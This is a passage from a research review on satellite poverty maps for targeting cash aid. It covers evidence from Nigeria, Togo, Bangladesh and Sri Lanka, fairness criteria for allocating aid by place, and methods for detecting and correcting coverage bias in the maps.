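| Who the programme pays | Satellite map | DHS with gaps filled by averages |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people | 6.75 million | 5.79 million |
| People who are not poor | 0.60 million | 1.56 million |
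| Poor people left out | 66.7 million | 67.7 million |

When aid follows the map, 92% of the money goes to the poor, compared with 79% under the survey alternative, a difference of nearly a million people. The number of poor people left out hardly changes because the budget is so small.

The map's advantage comes from targeting small areas. When the researchers targeted whole states, the survey did better, with 80% of transfers reaching the poor against 68% for the map. The DHS has enough interviews to give a reliable average for each state, and the map cannot improve on that. But Nigerian states have millions of people, so paying everyone in a few of them was not realistic.

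The 92% comes from a comparison of only the 464 wards, about 5% of the total, that both surveys had visited. Smythe and Blumenstock used this restriction to treat all the methods alike. But the map's model was trained on DHS clusters in these same wards, so the 92% describes the map where its reference data were best.

For the rest of the country, the map can be checked in the 1,552 wards that the second survey visited and the DHS did not. There its correlation with surveyed wealth was 0.76, compared with 0.79 in wards that had DHS interviews. The gap was wider among local government areas, 0.71 against 0.81, though it narrowed when the researchers dropped areas with few interviews in the second survey. On average, then, missing coverage reduced this map's accuracy only a little, though the researchers found a larger drop in very remote areas.

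They also found that the programme would give Hausa speakers, who mostly live in the poorer north, more aid than their share of the poor would justify, and would give Igbo speakers and households headed by women less. The same happened in a simulation that chose wards using the second survey. The map and the DHS produced similar imbalances, so most of the disparity comes from allocating aid by place.

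In January 2021 Nigeria began paying the urban poor through a programme that used the map and would eventually reach one million people. The headline figures above are for the whole country, but in the ten-country study the Nigerian map ranked urban places less well than rural ones. The government was therefore relying on the map for the harder task of ranking urban places, although Smythe and Blumenstock evaluated urban areas separately in an appendix.

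### Bangladesh

In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly and the government of Bangladesh gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, in the south of the country. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) used the programme to compare several ways of finding the poorest 21% of households. They measured consumption in 5,006 households and checked which ones each method would have chosen.

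The household questionnaire, a 45-question proxy means test, found 52% of the poorest households. A model based on phone records found 32%. Meetings in which 12 to 25 residents ranked their neighbours found 26%. A geographic map found 24%, barely better than the 21% a lottery would find. The map was a published deprivation index that combines official statistics, such as infant mortality, with satellite measures of buildings and night-time light. Choosing recipients by village or neighbourhood instead of by union, a larger unit, did not help.

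The table shows these results alongside those from Togo. The national figures for Togo cover only households whose phone numbers the researchers could match to phone records.

| Share of the poorest reached by | Togo, within the 100 poorest cantons | Togo, whole country | Bangladesh, three sub-districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| Small-area map using satellite data | 33% | 48% | 24% |
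| Survey map of prefectures | 39% | 45% | – |
| Neighbours' ranking | – | – | 26% |
| Phone records | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Household questionnaire | – | 63% | 52% |

Maps did well only in the national comparison. Within a small or uniformly poor area, most of the difference in wealth is between neighbours, and a map gives neighbours the same score no matter how good its reference data is.

Households without phones made up 4% of the Bangladeshi sample and were slightly better off than the others, at $6.49 per person a day compared with $6.15. People missing from the data are not always poorer, so the Togolese pattern may not hold elsewhere.

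The questionnaire is the most accurate method in both countries, but asking every household the questions costs money. Aiken and colleagues estimated $1.25 per household in Bangladesh, and cite a median of $4 in other studies. To weigh accuracy against cost, they calculated how much each method would raise people's welfare, counting an extra dollar as worth more to a poorer household. They expressed the result as a share of what perfect, free targeting would achieve. In Bangladesh the questionnaire achieved 58.5% and phone records 45.1%. In Togo, where the programme had to screen twice as many households with about the same budget, phone records achieved 68.1%, the questionnaire 65.7%, the satellite map of cantons 61.8% and a lottery 34.9%.

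The Togolese figure is a good argument for satellite maps. A map that misses half of the poorest people can still deliver most of the benefit of a far more expensive method if the budget is small and there are many people to screen. Satellite maps also don't need to be very accurate to improve on some older methods. A 2004 review by Coady and colleagues, cited in the Bangladesh study, found that a quarter of anti-poverty programmes in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones.

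### Simulated losses and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. The ten-country study distributed no money. The programmes in Togo, Nigeria and Bangladesh did, but the comparisons between methods are calculations of who would have received money under each one.

None of the three evaluations tested whether a coverage gap misdirected real payments. That would require measuring poverty in places that the reference data left out and establishing whether they would have qualified if the data had included them. In Togo the researchers surveyed people in cantons already selected using the map. In Nigeria the main comparison covered wards that both surveys had reached, but most of the country's wards had no interviews in either survey. In Bangladesh the team listed every household in 201 randomly chosen villages, which removed the gap before the comparison began.

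## By what standard is such an allocation unfair?

Any allocation based on a poverty map sends some aid to the wrong places. Whether these mistakes are unfair depends on the standard, and researchers have proposed several that conflict. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, distinguish at least six kinds of fairness. Most of this research concerns courts, lenders and employers, who make decisions about individuals. Aid agencies use poverty maps to make decisions about places, so the standards need some adapting.

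### Describing a place wrongly and giving it too little

Researchers distinguish allocative harm, which concerns what a group receives, from representational harm, which concerns how a system portrays the group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) traces the term "allocative harm" to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and divides such harm into lost money and lost opportunities. A poor household outside Togo's 100 selected cantons could suffer both, since it could not apply and so got no cash. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes representational harm as the result of outputs that change what people believe about a group, and so its standing in society. A map that shows every town as rich would be an example, even if nobody used it to hand out money.

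Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, give a formula for one kind of representational harm, stereotyping. They assume that an observer has one typical member of a group in mind, the exemplar, and sees every other member as closer to it than they really are:

perceived value = (1 − α) × true value + α × exemplar's value

The number α ranges from 0 (no stereotyping) to 1 (all members look the same). Suppose the exemplar for towns is a prosperous district with a wealth of 80 out of 100, and α is 0.5. A slum with a wealth of 20 then appears to have 50, while a village with the same wealth still appears to have 20, because the formula changes only the stereotyped group. Shrinkage, by contrast, pulls every place toward the overall average. If money goes to places that appear to have less than 30, the village gets it and the slum doesn't, so the representational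 harm causes an allocative one. Abbasi and colleagues derive similar effects for two standard prediction methods, including linear regression.

They suggest that choosing the data can introduce this kind of stereotyping. Leaving out the features that distinguish members of a group makes the members look more alike. Satellite images do this to some extent, because they show roofs and roads but not rents, debts or wages. In their ten-country study, Aiken and colleagues compare this to stereotyping. In each country, two dimensions captured at least 90% of the variation in the 4,000 numbers that described the images, and those numbers largely separated urban from rural places.

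This evidence only suggests stereotyping, though. Images of two rural places were more alike, on average, than images of two urban places, but the countryside may really be more uniform. To prove stereotyping, one would have to know how much the places truly differ. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that the two groups would look essentially the same without the distortion. That assumption is not plausible for town and country, since towns were richer on average in all ten countries.

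The two harms need different remedies. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) relates them to an older distinction in political philosophy, between unfairness that transferring resources can correct and unfairness in how people relate to each other. A government that discovers it missed a slum can pay the residents next month. But if it keeps using the same map for its statistics, officials will still think of the slum as well off when they plan schools or clinics.

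### Four ways to be equal

Most of the technical literature deals with allocation, and its criteria compare rates between groups. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) treats the main ones as special cases of equality of opportunity. For aid to urban and rural places, they are:

- Equal shares: the same percentage of urban and rural places get aid.
- Equal exclusion error: a poor place is equally likely to miss out in either group.
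- Equal precision: the same percentage of the funded places in each group are really poor.
- Equal accuracy: the programme makes the right decision, to fund or not to fund, for the same percentage of places in each group.

Some researchers add a fifth rate, the false positive rate, which is the percentage of non-poor places that get aid. It differs from inclusion error, which is a percentage of the funded places.

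Suppose a country has 100 urban places, 20 of them poor, and 100 rural places, 60 of them poor. The government has money for 80 places. It funds 20 urban places, 15 of them poor, and 60 rural places, 45 of them poor. In both groups, it misses 25% of the poor places (exclusion error), and 75% of the places it funds are poor (precision). But it mistakenly funds 5 of the 80 non-poor urban places (6%) and 15 of the 40 non-poor rural places (38%).

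The gap is unavoidable, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows with a formula:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − e)

Here p is the share of the group that is poor, v is precision and e is exclusion error. The correctly funded places make up p × (1 − e) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − v) ÷ v, the number of mistaken grants for each correct one, gives the mistaken grants as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the non-poor places, which is the false positive rate. With v at 75% and e at 25% in both groups, that rate is 6.25% for urban places, where p is 20%, and 37.5% for rural places, where p is 60%. If precision and exclusion error are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if poverty is equally common in both or the map makes no mistakes.

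Chouldechova worked this out to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that high-risk labels were equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct, but 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates inevitable.

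The government in the example could spend its money in other ways. The table shows four, with the urban figure before the rural one.

| Allocation | Poor places funded | Non-poor places funded | Exclusion error | Precision | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision and exclusion error | 15 / 45 | 5 / 15 | 25% / 25% | 75% / 75% | 6% / 38% | 90% / 70% |
| Equal error rates, as nearly as whole places allow | 15 / 45 | 13 / 7 | 25% / 25% | 54% / 87% | 16% / 18% | 82% / 78% |
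| Equal shares, with no ranking mistakes within either group | 20 / 40 | 20 / 0 | 0% / 33% | 50% / 100% | 25% / 0% | 80% / 80% |
| All the money to rural places | 0 / 60 | 0 / 20 | 100% / 0% | – / 75% | 0% / 50% | 80% / 80% |

All four allocations fund 60 poor places and 20 that are not poor, so they have the same recall, 75%. Equal accuracy in urban and rural areas is a weak safeguard. It holds even when the government funds no urban places, because missing 20 poor towns counts the same as making 20 mistaken grants in the countryside.

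Requiring both equal precision and equal false positive rates would be worse. There are twice as many non-poor urban places as non-poor rural ones, so urban places would have to receive two thirds of the grants, about 53. Only 20 urban places are poor, so precision could be at most 38%, below the 40% expected from a lottery.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. Suppose a map scores each place by its probability of being poor. They consider three conditions. First, the scores should be correct within each group, so that about 30% of urban places with a score of 30% are poor, and likewise for rural places. Second, poor places should have the same average score in both groups. Third, non-poor places should also have the same average score in both groups.

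A little algebra shows the conflict. Call the average score of poor places x and that of non-poor places y. If the probabilities are correct, each group's average score equals its poverty rate:

urban: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

rural: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which describes a perfect map. If both groups had the same poverty rate, the two equations would be identical and an imperfect map could satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a map can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the poverty rates are nearly equal. The result applies to officials who judge places by eye as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which condition should be relaxed.

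Comparing aid with criminal justice helps with the choice. A false positive in court punishes someone who has done nothing to deserve it, whereas a false positive in an aid programme gives someone money and hurts the poor elsewhere who could have had it. Chouldechova thinks that for penalties it may sometimes be best to give up equal precision so that both error rates can be equal. In the example, going from the first row of the table to the second would move eight grants from non-poor rural places to non-poor urban ones, and no poor place would gain or lose. The remaining complaint is that a rural place just above the poverty line is six times as likely to get aid as an urban place in the same position.

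### Places or people?

The example counts places rather than the people who need the money. Suppose each urban place has 2,000 residents and each rural place has 500. In poor places 60% of residents are poor, and in the others 20% are. The government pays everyone in the 80 places it selects.

| | Poor people | Reached when exclusion error by place is 25% in both groups | Reached with a perfect map |
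|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 56,000 | 20,000 (36%) | 24,000 (43%) |
| Rural | 22,000 | 15,000 (68%) | 18,000 (82%) |

In this example, an allocation that treats poor places equally misses 64% of the urban poor and 32% of the rural poor. A perfect map hardly helps, because most poor urban people live in places that are not poor overall. An auditor would find a lot of unfairness by counting people but none by counting places.

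Even with an accurate map, targeting aid by location is therefore less efficient than targeting it by household. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that reducing extreme poverty to 1% would cost 45% more if governments chose recipients by region and by urban or rural location than if they used full household survey data. It still calls the purely geographic approach plausible because it does not consider the extra cost prohibitive. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) found that, for door-to-door visits to prevent evictions, targeting individual households reached considerably more high-risk tenants than targeting neighbourhoods, even in a highly segregated metropolitan area where the risk was concentrated.

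All of these criteria also depend on what "poor" means. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues compared the 25 divisions with the lowest asset index with the 25 that had the most consumption poverty, out of 331. Only 17 were in both groups, so a map that reproduced the asset index perfectly would still miss 8 of the 25 divisions where the most people can't afford enough to live on.

### Which mistakes should count most?

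One position is that officials should make as few mistakes as possible. Money is short, and any rule that takes a grant from the place most likely to be poor will, on average, leave more poor places out. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used court data from Broward County, Florida, to show that the trade-off between fairness constraints and a decision-maker's objective can be large in practice.

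But the four allocations in the table contain the same number of mistakes, so this standard gives no reason to prefer any of them, including the one that leaves out every poor town. It also allows mistakes to fall mainly on a small group. Inness (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes an area where most people live in houses along paved roads and a few low-income families live in metal-roofed huts. A model can get the huts wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

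Judging an allocation by its number of mistakes may also direct effort to the wrong place. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) finds that improving a model is sometimes less valuable than expanding the capacity to screen people. The most accurate method is also not always the best use of money. Using data from Bangladesh and Togo, Aiken and colleagues estimate that targeting by phone records would maximise welfare for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, although household questionnaires identify the poor more accurately.

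A second position gives priority to the worst off. In the United Nations' *Transforming our world*, the agenda that set the Sustainable Development Goals, member states pledge to leave no one behind and to try to "reach the furthest behind first". UNDP's *What does it mean to leave no one behind?* (2018) names place of residence as one of five factors that explain who is left behind, along with discrimination, socio-economic status, governance and vulnerability to shocks. The moral case is that $20 matters more to a family that can't buy food than to one just below the poverty line. On this view, the table leaves out the most important fact, how poor the 20 missed places are.

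It is hard to decide how much priority to give the poorest. If the same money could help 1,000 people just below the poverty line or 600 in extreme poverty in a remote valley, the pledge favours the 600, but it does not specify at what numbers that choice would change. The policy also needs good information about how deep poverty is, which shrinkage hides, especially in remote areas with few surveyed clusters.

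Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defend a third position, which for aid means that equally eligible people should have the same chance of being missed. Their main argument is that this rule shifts the burden of uncertainty from poor people to the agency. Suppose a map misses 40% of poor rural places and 10% of poor urban ones because the survey covered few villages. An agency that only minimises total error can accept this, leaving the rural poor without aid because of bad data. Under Hardt's rule, the agency has to fund additional rural places that may or may not be poor until the two rates match, so it wastes some money on places that are not poor. Better data on villages would reduce that waste, which gives the agency a reason to collect them.

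Hardt and colleagues reject equal shares for two reasons that also apply to maps. First, equal shares can rule out a perfect map, since rural places in the example would get 40 grants even though 60 of them are poor. Second, an agency could satisfy the rule by choosing carefully among urban places and at random among rural ones. They note that this can easily happen when a group has little or no training data, as is the case for remote villages.

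An agency can also equalise error rates by making things worse for the group that does better. If it misses 40% of the rural poor and 10% of the urban poor, it could miss 40% of both. Inness raises a related case, in which a model misses disaster damage slightly more often in rich communities than in poor ones. Equalising the error rates would require a correction in favour of the rich, even though they are better able to cope with a disaster.

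A limit on exclusion error avoids this problem because it does not require treating anyone worse. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) propose a way to guarantee such a limit. Their satellite model explained 75% of the variation in neighbourhood wealth across Africa, but its best estimates misclassified 20% of neighbourhoods below their poverty line as above it. They therefore let the model leave doubtful cases undecided, and used surveyed neighbourhoods to set the margins so that it would wrongly place at most 5% of the poor ones above the line. The model then decided 69% of cases. In their simulation of aid allocation for 17 countries, survey teams visit the undecided neighbourhoods.

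The guarantee covers the average across all neighbourhoods, and Pettersson and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for particular groups. If a tenth of poor neighbourhoods are remote, a programme could miss 30% of them and 2% of the others and still be under the 5% limit. The researchers suggest calibrating separately for each group that has its own survey data. The limit also counts missing a neighbourhood just below the line the same as missing a destitute one, so it does not satisfy people who think the worst off should come first.

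### Consent, explanation and appeal

Some people think the standard should concern how a decision was made as well as who benefited. Equal exclusion error does not help a family that was wrongly left out, but an appeal could get it the money. Residents also know things that no image shows. Inness argues that regional staff would notice at once if a programme had skipped a whole community. The incompatibility results strengthen the case because they show that no method can satisfy every criterion, so somebody has to choose. Inness points out that this is a decision for policy or society rather than computer science, and the people whom mistakes will harm have a good claim to take part. UNDP's *What does it Mean to Leave no one Behind?* sets out a framework that includes ways for marginalised communities to give feedback and get a response.

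Satellite maps do badly by this standard. An agency can ask for consent before it uses a household's phone records, but nobody asks villages for consent to satellite images. The scores are hard to explain because they come from thousands of numbers with no everyday meaning. They are even harder to appeal, because a family can prove that it is poor, but only a new survey could show that its ward's average is wrong.

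Procedure also has weaknesses. In Bangladesh, meetings of residents were barely better than the map at finding the poorest households. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, and cites research on how prone these tests are to misreporting and collusion. Satellite data are much harder to falsify. Appeals favour people who have heard of the programme, can read the rules and can reach an office, so they may help the remote poor least. Procedure therefore works better alongside a limit on exclusion error than in place of one.

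Fair procedures and equal error rates cannot make up for a bad policy. Tech Policy Press' *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* argues that flagging poor families for fraud at the same rate across racial lines does not justify mass surveillance of the poor. In aid, the equivalent problem is usually that the budget is too small, as in the Nigerian simulation, where most poor people got nothing under either method.

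### People who are in no group

Comparing only urban and rural places can hide people in two ways. First, a group can be too broad. Suppose 10 of the 60 poor rural places in the example are remote, and the 15 that the programme missed include all 10. The exclusion error is then 100% for remote places and 10% for the other rural ones, but the rural average is still 25%, the same as in the towns. An auditor could find this by splitting the rural group, as long as the data show which places are remote. As Inness notes, someone has to know in advance which groups to check.

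Places missing from the data altogether are harder to deal with. Suppose the country also has 20 poor hamlets that appear on no list. The programme has then missed 35 of 80 poor rural places, or 44%, but the auditor still calculates 25% and finds town and country equal. All the criteria have this problem, because each one requires knowing whether a place is poor, which group it belongs to and whether it got aid. Hardt and colleagues assume these data are available. Chouldechova raises a similar concern about her own results, because her data record new arrests, not new crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, a fairness test may be misleading.

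This objection applies to the measurements rather than the standards. People in the hamlets have the same claim to aid whether or not anyone can calculate their exclusion error. But the standards differ in how much they help these people. UNDP's framework asks governments to fill gaps in data as part of finding out who is being left behind. A right of appeal helps if residents of an unlisted hamlet can come forward, but not if applicants must already be on a register, as they had to be in Togo.

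Hardt's argument about incentives does not work here. An agency has a reason to improve its data on a group only when it can see that the group is doing badly, and the missing hamlets add nothing to its measured errors. If it surveyed them, its measured rural exclusion error would rise from 25% to 44%, and the programme would look less fair.

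## How can a biased map be detected when the evidence is missing too?

Researchers usually test a poverty map on clusters held out from the survey used to train it, so the test data lack the same kinds of places as the training data. Tan and colleagues note that surveys are often sparse where deprivation is most severe, so the places that would reveal the worst errors are also the most likely to be missing.

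Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, distinguishes gaps in the training data, which can make a model worse, from gaps in the test data, which can prevent anyone from measuring how good it is. An agency can still learn a lot, and it makes sense to start with the one check that needs no poverty data.

### Compare the survey with an independent list

The analyst needs a list of settlements from a source other than the census used to design the survey. Building maps made from satellite images are the best candidates, although they are weakest for small, scattered settlements. The analyst sorts the listed settlements by size, remoteness and region, then counts the survey clusters in each group. If a survey of 400 clusters was meant to sample in proportion to population, a group with 10% of the population should have about 40 clusters, and a much lower count suggests that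 the survey underrepresents that group.

| Kind of place | Share of places on the list | Share of people | Clusters expected | Clusters in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban neighbourhoods | 10% | 35% | 140 | 150 |
| Accessible villages | 50% | 45% | 180 | 196 |
| Remote villages | 25% | 15% | 60 | 48 |
| Remote hamlets | 15% | 5% | 20 | 6 |

Chance would shift the number of hamlet clusters by about four, so 6 instead of 20 means the census list left hamlets out or survey teams did not reach them.

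*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) describes a version of this check that needs no groups. It measures the distance from every place on the map to the nearest training place, and from every training place to the nearest other training place. The two sets of distances are similar if the training places are spread evenly. If the training places are bunched along roads, most have a close neighbour while much of the map is far from any of them. The Wasserstein distance measures this difference as the average amount by which one set of distances would have to shift to match the other.

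Researchers can measure how far a place is from the training data by its model inputs as well as in kilometres. The "area of applicability" is the part of the map where the inputs are at least as similar to the training data as the test inputs were. Outside it, an agency has no good reason to trust the accuracy figure. This check works only if the inputs record what makes a place different. In the earlier example of the two lines, the check would flag nothing because remote and accessible neighbourhoods had the same range of built-up area, even though the map overstated remote wealth by 9 points.

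### Measure recall for each group, at the programme's own budget

The other checks need a measure of poverty in the places tested. The September 2026 study of Sri Lanka by Algama and colleagues illustrates the whole procedure well because its census asset index covers all 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, the country's smallest units. They built the index starting with 109 variables on households, housing and belongings. Their model's inputs were 2013 call records from two mobile operators, satellite measurements such as night-time light, and features that a neural network extracted from satellite images.

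The team trained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to recognise the 13.8% of the country's 331 Divisional Secretariat Divisions (subdistricts) that fell below a fixed cut-off on the index, then ranked divisions by their predicted chance of being poor. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time training on 80% of the divisions and testing on the rest.

With enough money for a quarter of the divisions, the model found 83% of the poorest quarter. Choosing the divisions that were darkest at night found 45%, and choosing at random would find 25%. Choosing the most densely populated divisions found only 1.6%, so hardly any of the poorest divisions are densely populated. The team notes that this shows only that they ranked in the wrong direction. Choosing the least densely populated divisions first might have been a harder baseline to beat than night lights, but the team did not report it.

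Aid for a quarter of the country would take a large budget. Recall fell to 55% when the task was to find the poorest 100 divisions, and was 65% for the poorest 500. An agency therefore needs to know the recall for the number of places it can afford to help.

An evaluation also needs to report recall for each group. If 12% of the poorest places are remote, a map could find 90% of the others and only 30% of the remote ones and still have 83% recall overall. In Sri Lanka, the model ranked rural divisions better than urban ones, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.52 respectively. All 1,925 divisions below the training cut-off were rural, so the model had no poor urban divisions to learn from. Algama and colleagues warn that this does not mean Sri Lanka has no urban poverty. Calculating the recall of a programme for the cities would first require a different measure of poverty.

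Checks by group can reveal bias only in the groups someone thought to check, so the team also looked at "spatially isolated" divisions, whose asset index differs sharply from the average of their eight nearest neighbours. A slum beside a rich suburb is isolated in this sense, but a remote hamlet among equally poor hamlets is not.

The average error was 10.8% higher in the most isolated third of divisions than in the least isolated third. The relationship is weak overall (rank correlation 0.079), and the error rises mainly among the most extreme cases. The isolated group includes rich enclaves as well as poor ones, so the 10.8% does not measure how often poor enclaves lose aid. Isolation also cannot be used to flag places without data, because calculating it requires the census index. Adding inputs that described how each division's satellite measurements differed from its neighbours' raised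 recall by only 0.17 points.

### Hold out whole districts or provinces

In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found that recall was 4.1 points higher when they split the divisions at random than when they kept each subdistrict's divisions together. Part of the difference comes from having neighbouring divisions in the training data, and part arises because predicting for a new area is harder. They do not separate the two effects.

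Even the 83% measured with whole subdistricts held out could be too high, because adjacent subdistricts resemble each other and can share phone towers. The team also could not establish whether the neural network that extracted image features had been trained on poverty labels from the test divisions.

Holding out a whole province more closely imitates a survey that skipped a region. As described earlier, recall ranged from 94% in Western Province to 46% in Northern Province. Northern Province's recall rose to 97% when the budget covered three quarters of its divisions, but a lottery with that budget would reach 75%. Its 46% can't be compared with the 45% for night lights, which is a national figure, because the team did not test night lights one province at a time. An agency whose survey skipped a region in conflict should probably plan for a result like Northern Province's rather than the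 average.

### The dispute over spatial hold-outs

Researchers who map forests and soils have argued for years about whether to hold out whole areas when testing a map, because the choice changes the results so much. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a map of forest biomass in central Africa whose R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test. For a global map of nematodes (tiny worms), R² was 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 with spatial ones.

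Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that spatial hold-outs misstate map accuracy. A map's accuracy is an average over all the places on it, including the many close to training data. A spatial hold-out tests the model only on places far from training data, where it does worst.

Wadoux and colleagues tested ways of estimating a map's error using a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km. They treated this map as the truth so that they could calculate the real error of any model. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest and estimated its error in several ways, repeating this 500 times for each of three sampling plans. Spatial hold-outs overstated the error under every plan. Random splits were nearly right when the training cells were spread out, but understated the error when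 the cells were clustered. Only a fresh random sample of the whole area was reliably right.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the simulation and added two cases, one in which the training cells missed some areas and one in which the model had to predict for a new region. They recommend choosing test places that are about as far from the training places as the rest of the map is. This gave reliable estimates of accuracy except in the new region, where even spatial hold-outs made the map look better than it was.

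Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions, as Rolf points out.

| Test | Question it answers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of surveyed places | How accurate is the map around the surveyed places? | Too optimistic if the survey is clustered or left areas out |
| Whole districts or provinces held out | How would the model do in an area with no survey? | Too pessimistic for areas the survey covers well |
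| Hold-out matched to the map's distances | How accurate is the whole map, given where the survey went? | Too optimistic if an area is unlike all the surveyed ones |
| Fresh random sample of all places | How accurate is the finished map? | Wrong if some places had no chance of selection |

For poverty maps, it is fairly clear that validating the model means testing how well it works where it has no local data, although Wadoux and colleagues object that nobody has properly defined what it means to validate a model rather than a map. The Relative Wealth Index covers 79 countries that supplied no training surveys, and their governments need to know how well the model works there.

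Random splits are easier to justify for aid maps in countries with a recent DHS than for most forest maps, because the DHS picks its clusters at random with known probabilities. With the right weights, a random split gives a fair estimate of accuracy for places on the census list. No split can do this for hamlets missing from the list or districts the planners excluded, because those places had no chance of selection.

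### A benchmark scored on the worse group

PovertyMap-WILDS, a standard test that machine-learning researchers have used since 2021, combines two of these checks by scoring each group separately and holding out whole countries. It contains satellite images of 19,669 DHS clusters in 23 African countries. Researchers train a model on 13 or 14 countries, test it on four or five others, and repeat this for five divisions of the countries. They calculate the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth separately for urban and rural clusters, and the lower of the two is the main score. This prevents a model from scoring well just by distinguishing urban from rural areas, which accounted for much of the maps' accuracy in the ten-country study.

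Ordinary training gives a correlation of 0.78 overall but only 0.45 in the worse group, usually the rural one. In one of the benchmark's original experiments, researchers kept the training set the same size but drew it from all the countries, including those in the test. The rural correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.60 and the urban one from 0.59 to 0.65, so leaving a country out of training had lowered the correlation more in its rural areas than in its urban ones.

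*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) raised the average correlation to 0.82 overall and 0.57 in the worse group by giving the model each place's coordinates, processed by a network that other researchers had trained on Flickr photographs. *Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) adjusts the model to a new place using a few satellite images and no survey data. It reached 0.860 overall and 0.580 in the worse group, compared with 0.839 and 0.517 for ordinary fine-tuning. These scores come from only one of the five divisions of countries, so they are not comparable with Crasto and Rolf's averages. A correlation of 0.58 still explains only about a third of the variation in wealth within the worse group.

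The overall score hides most of the bias. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the overall correlation fell from 0.868 for new clusters in the training countries to 0.830 in ten countries left out of training, which looks harmless.

The worse-group score can also miss bias. Every test cluster comes from the DHS, so places that the DHS missed are in neither group. A correlation also does not change if the map overstates every village's wealth by the same amount. The map in the two-line example would get a perfect score of 1 within each group, but aid allocated with it would still go to the wrong neighbourhood. Researchers need to report each group's average signed error alongside the correlation.

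### Test against a different measure of poverty

All the Sri Lankan figures so far compare the model with an asset index. Algama and colleagues also checked the index against estimates of consumption poverty in each subdistrict, which the national statistics department and the World Bank had made from the 2012 census and a 2012–13 survey of household income and spending.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.65. They were closest at the ends, where a subdistrict's position differed by an average of 12.8 percentile points, compared with 28.2 in the middle third. Even so, only 17 of the 25 poorest subdistricts by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets.

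Both measures in this comparison use the census, which probably inflates their agreement, while errors in the consumption estimates reduce it. The team did not compare the model's own ranking with consumption. Multiplying 83% by 17/25 would not show how well the two match, because the figures describe different units and cut-offs, and the divisions that the model misses may or may not be the ones that are poor by consumption.

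The better measure of poverty depends on the programme. Assets build up over years, so an asset index is a reasonable guide to long-term poverty, but emergency cash is meant for people who can't buy enough now. A second survey can also reveal coverage gaps if it drew its sample from a different list, because two surveys based on the same old census will miss the same hamlets.

### Count the test places in each group

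Recall for a small group may be estimated from only a few places. If a map finds 3 of the 5 poorest remote hamlets in a test, its recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 88%. For 12 of 20 hamlets the interval is 39% to 78%, and for 120 of 200 it is 53% to 67%. The true intervals are wider if the hamlets are close together, because neighbouring places tend to have similar errors.

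Repeating the split does not solve this, because the 1,000 repetitions in Sri Lanka all use the same 2012 census and the same asset index. They show how much recall depends on which subdistricts are in the test. The team had no confidence intervals for the differences between its data sources, such as the gap in finding the 25 poorest subdistricts between 86% with all inputs and 69% with satellite data alone. The data are also more than a decade old, and Algama and colleagues caution that the results do not show how well such a map would work today.

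Only 6 of the 400 clusters in the survey above were in remote hamlets, so holding back a fifth of the survey for testing would leave about one of them in the test set. Researchers can rotate the test set so that each of the 6 is tested, but they still can't test more than 6. If a group has no test places, its recall is unknown, and researchers should state this in their report on the map so that readers don't assume the national figure applies.

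## Do reweighting and recalibration repair the map?

An agency whose survey includes too few remote clusters can try to correct the map without interviewing more people. It can reweight the data by counting under-covered kinds of place more heavily when training the model. It can also recalibrate the map by adjusting the finished scores, or the cut-off for aid, separately for each group of places. Both methods reuse the existing survey, so neither adds information about places the survey missed.

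### Counting each remote cluster five times

Training minimises the sum of each group's error times its share of the clusters (α), but an aid agency cares about each group's share of the country (γ). Rolf and colleagues give the standard correction, which multiplies every cluster's error by

weight = γ ÷ α

The α then cancels, and training minimises the national error.

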